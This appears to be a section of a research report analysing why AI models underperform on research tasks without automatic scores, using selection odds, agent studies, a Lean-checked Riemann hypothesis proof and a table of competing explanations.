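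The agents in the first study could succeed without much taste because they could measure the result of every idea. Suppose instead that a team picks one of eight proposals by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win three comparisons, so its chance of being picked is 0.6³ ≈ 22% if each judgment is right 60% of the time, 0.77³ ≈ 46% at 77%, and 12.5% if the team chooses at random. An agent can try all eight if each takes a day to test on a small model, but when each takes a research group two years, most of the outcome depends on the choice.

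The agents' success also doesn't show that their first ideas were better than the researchers'. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with the human ideas, and discarding what fails can produce a good method from mostly mediocre ideas. The faults were chosen because researchers already knew how to measure them. Someone first had to notice that sycophancy was a problem and design a test for it, which is much like the evaluation design that METR's models did poorly on.

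### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 is the clearest case of work where discovery is very hard but checking is exact. On November 20, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in the formal language Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

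Lean can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones, but not that an unfinished approach is promising. Millions of correct steps may bring the proof no closer to completion. Whoever works on such a proof has to decide repeatedly which approach to pursue, with little guidance until an intermediate result is complete. The proof therefore shows that AI can do some work that requires a great deal of judgment, provided that the final result and some of the intermediate ones can be checked exactly.

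Some of the judgment came from Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude also didn't have to choose the problem, since mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the statement was and why it mattered. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it accepted both the 17.4-million-line proof and the version that was 229 times shorter. Claude had a clear goal when it shortened the proof because length is easy to count, but there is no similar count for whether people learn anything from reading it.

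Without a description of how Anthropic trained the model, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning on formal proofs produced this result. The model may have practised on Lean, which could provide a perfect verifiable reward, or on proofs in ordinary language with a trained verifier, as DeepSeek's proof writer did. It may also have benefited from better pretraining, or from trying many approaches while it worked and using Lean to reject the wrong ones. Separating these explanations would require comparing versions of the model that differ in only one of these factors and use the same amount of inference compute.

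Giving outside assessors access to private information doesn't always help the public decide. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

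Mathematicians rarely publish their failed approaches, and no published record showed how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it. A model contributed most of a proof despite the scarcity of such records on the web. Whatever trial and error it needed came from its own attempts, during training or while it worked, or from Alpöge's guidance.

### Three explanations for the gap

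Models could do worse on work without an automatic score for three different reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|
| Training had no reward for such work | A reliable score, even without new records of how people do the work |
| Training had no process data for such work | Records of people doing it, even without a score |
| The work is harder for everyone | Neither of these in particular, since human experts should also do badly |

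The August studies fit the first explanation best. Agents did well at safety research when they could measure the result and badly when they had to judge proposals on paper. But without a score, developers can't easily reward the work in training, and the agent gets no feedback while it works. These studies don't separate the two effects. In the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, the agents had feedback while they worked, which might have been enough for them to succeed even if nobody had trained them on similar tasks. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

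Complex inference code doesn't fit any simple version of this explanation. Programs can test the results, but agents still failed at three quarters of these tasks. A score helps only if attempts sometimes succeed and the tests cover what matters.

Some of the low scores reflect tasks that are hard for everyone, but that doesn't explain why models did worse than people. The choices in TASTE were hard even for people, whose estimated score was 77%, but the best model scored only 60%. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is unclear whether the same is true of OpenAI's delegated tasks, because the share that a researcher would finish in the same two to four hours with the same instructions is unknown, though it is certainly below 100%.

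*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that make a task relatively easy for AI, meaning that models do better on it than the time it takes humans would suggest. Almost none of the features, which were chosen in advance, predicted this on METR's tasks. The exception was whether a task needs only known approaches, and that was barely significant on one measure. The author still believes AI is unusually strong at certain kinds of work, and suggests the pattern may be easier to see outside this suite. All the tasks in the suite have automatic scores, so the analysis can't show how models do on tasks without them.

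The lack of process data is the hardest explanation to test. Little research judgment is on public record, since journals publish the papers they accept, while rejected proposals and the discussions about them mostly stay private. In mathematics, models could apparently make up for a similar lack with their own attempts, because an exact check separated those that worked from those that didn't. Without such a check, a model can still write thousands of attempts at choosing a research direction, but nobody knows which ones to learn from, so the missing reward also prevents models from making up for the missing data.

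An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on records of experts' deliberations over pairs of proposals, train another copy on the same pairs with only a reward for choosing the experts' favourite, and test both on new pairs. If the first copy improved much more, the lack of such records would matter in its own right. The 92 pairs in TASTE are far too few for this, and most of the experts' deliberations would have to be recorded first.
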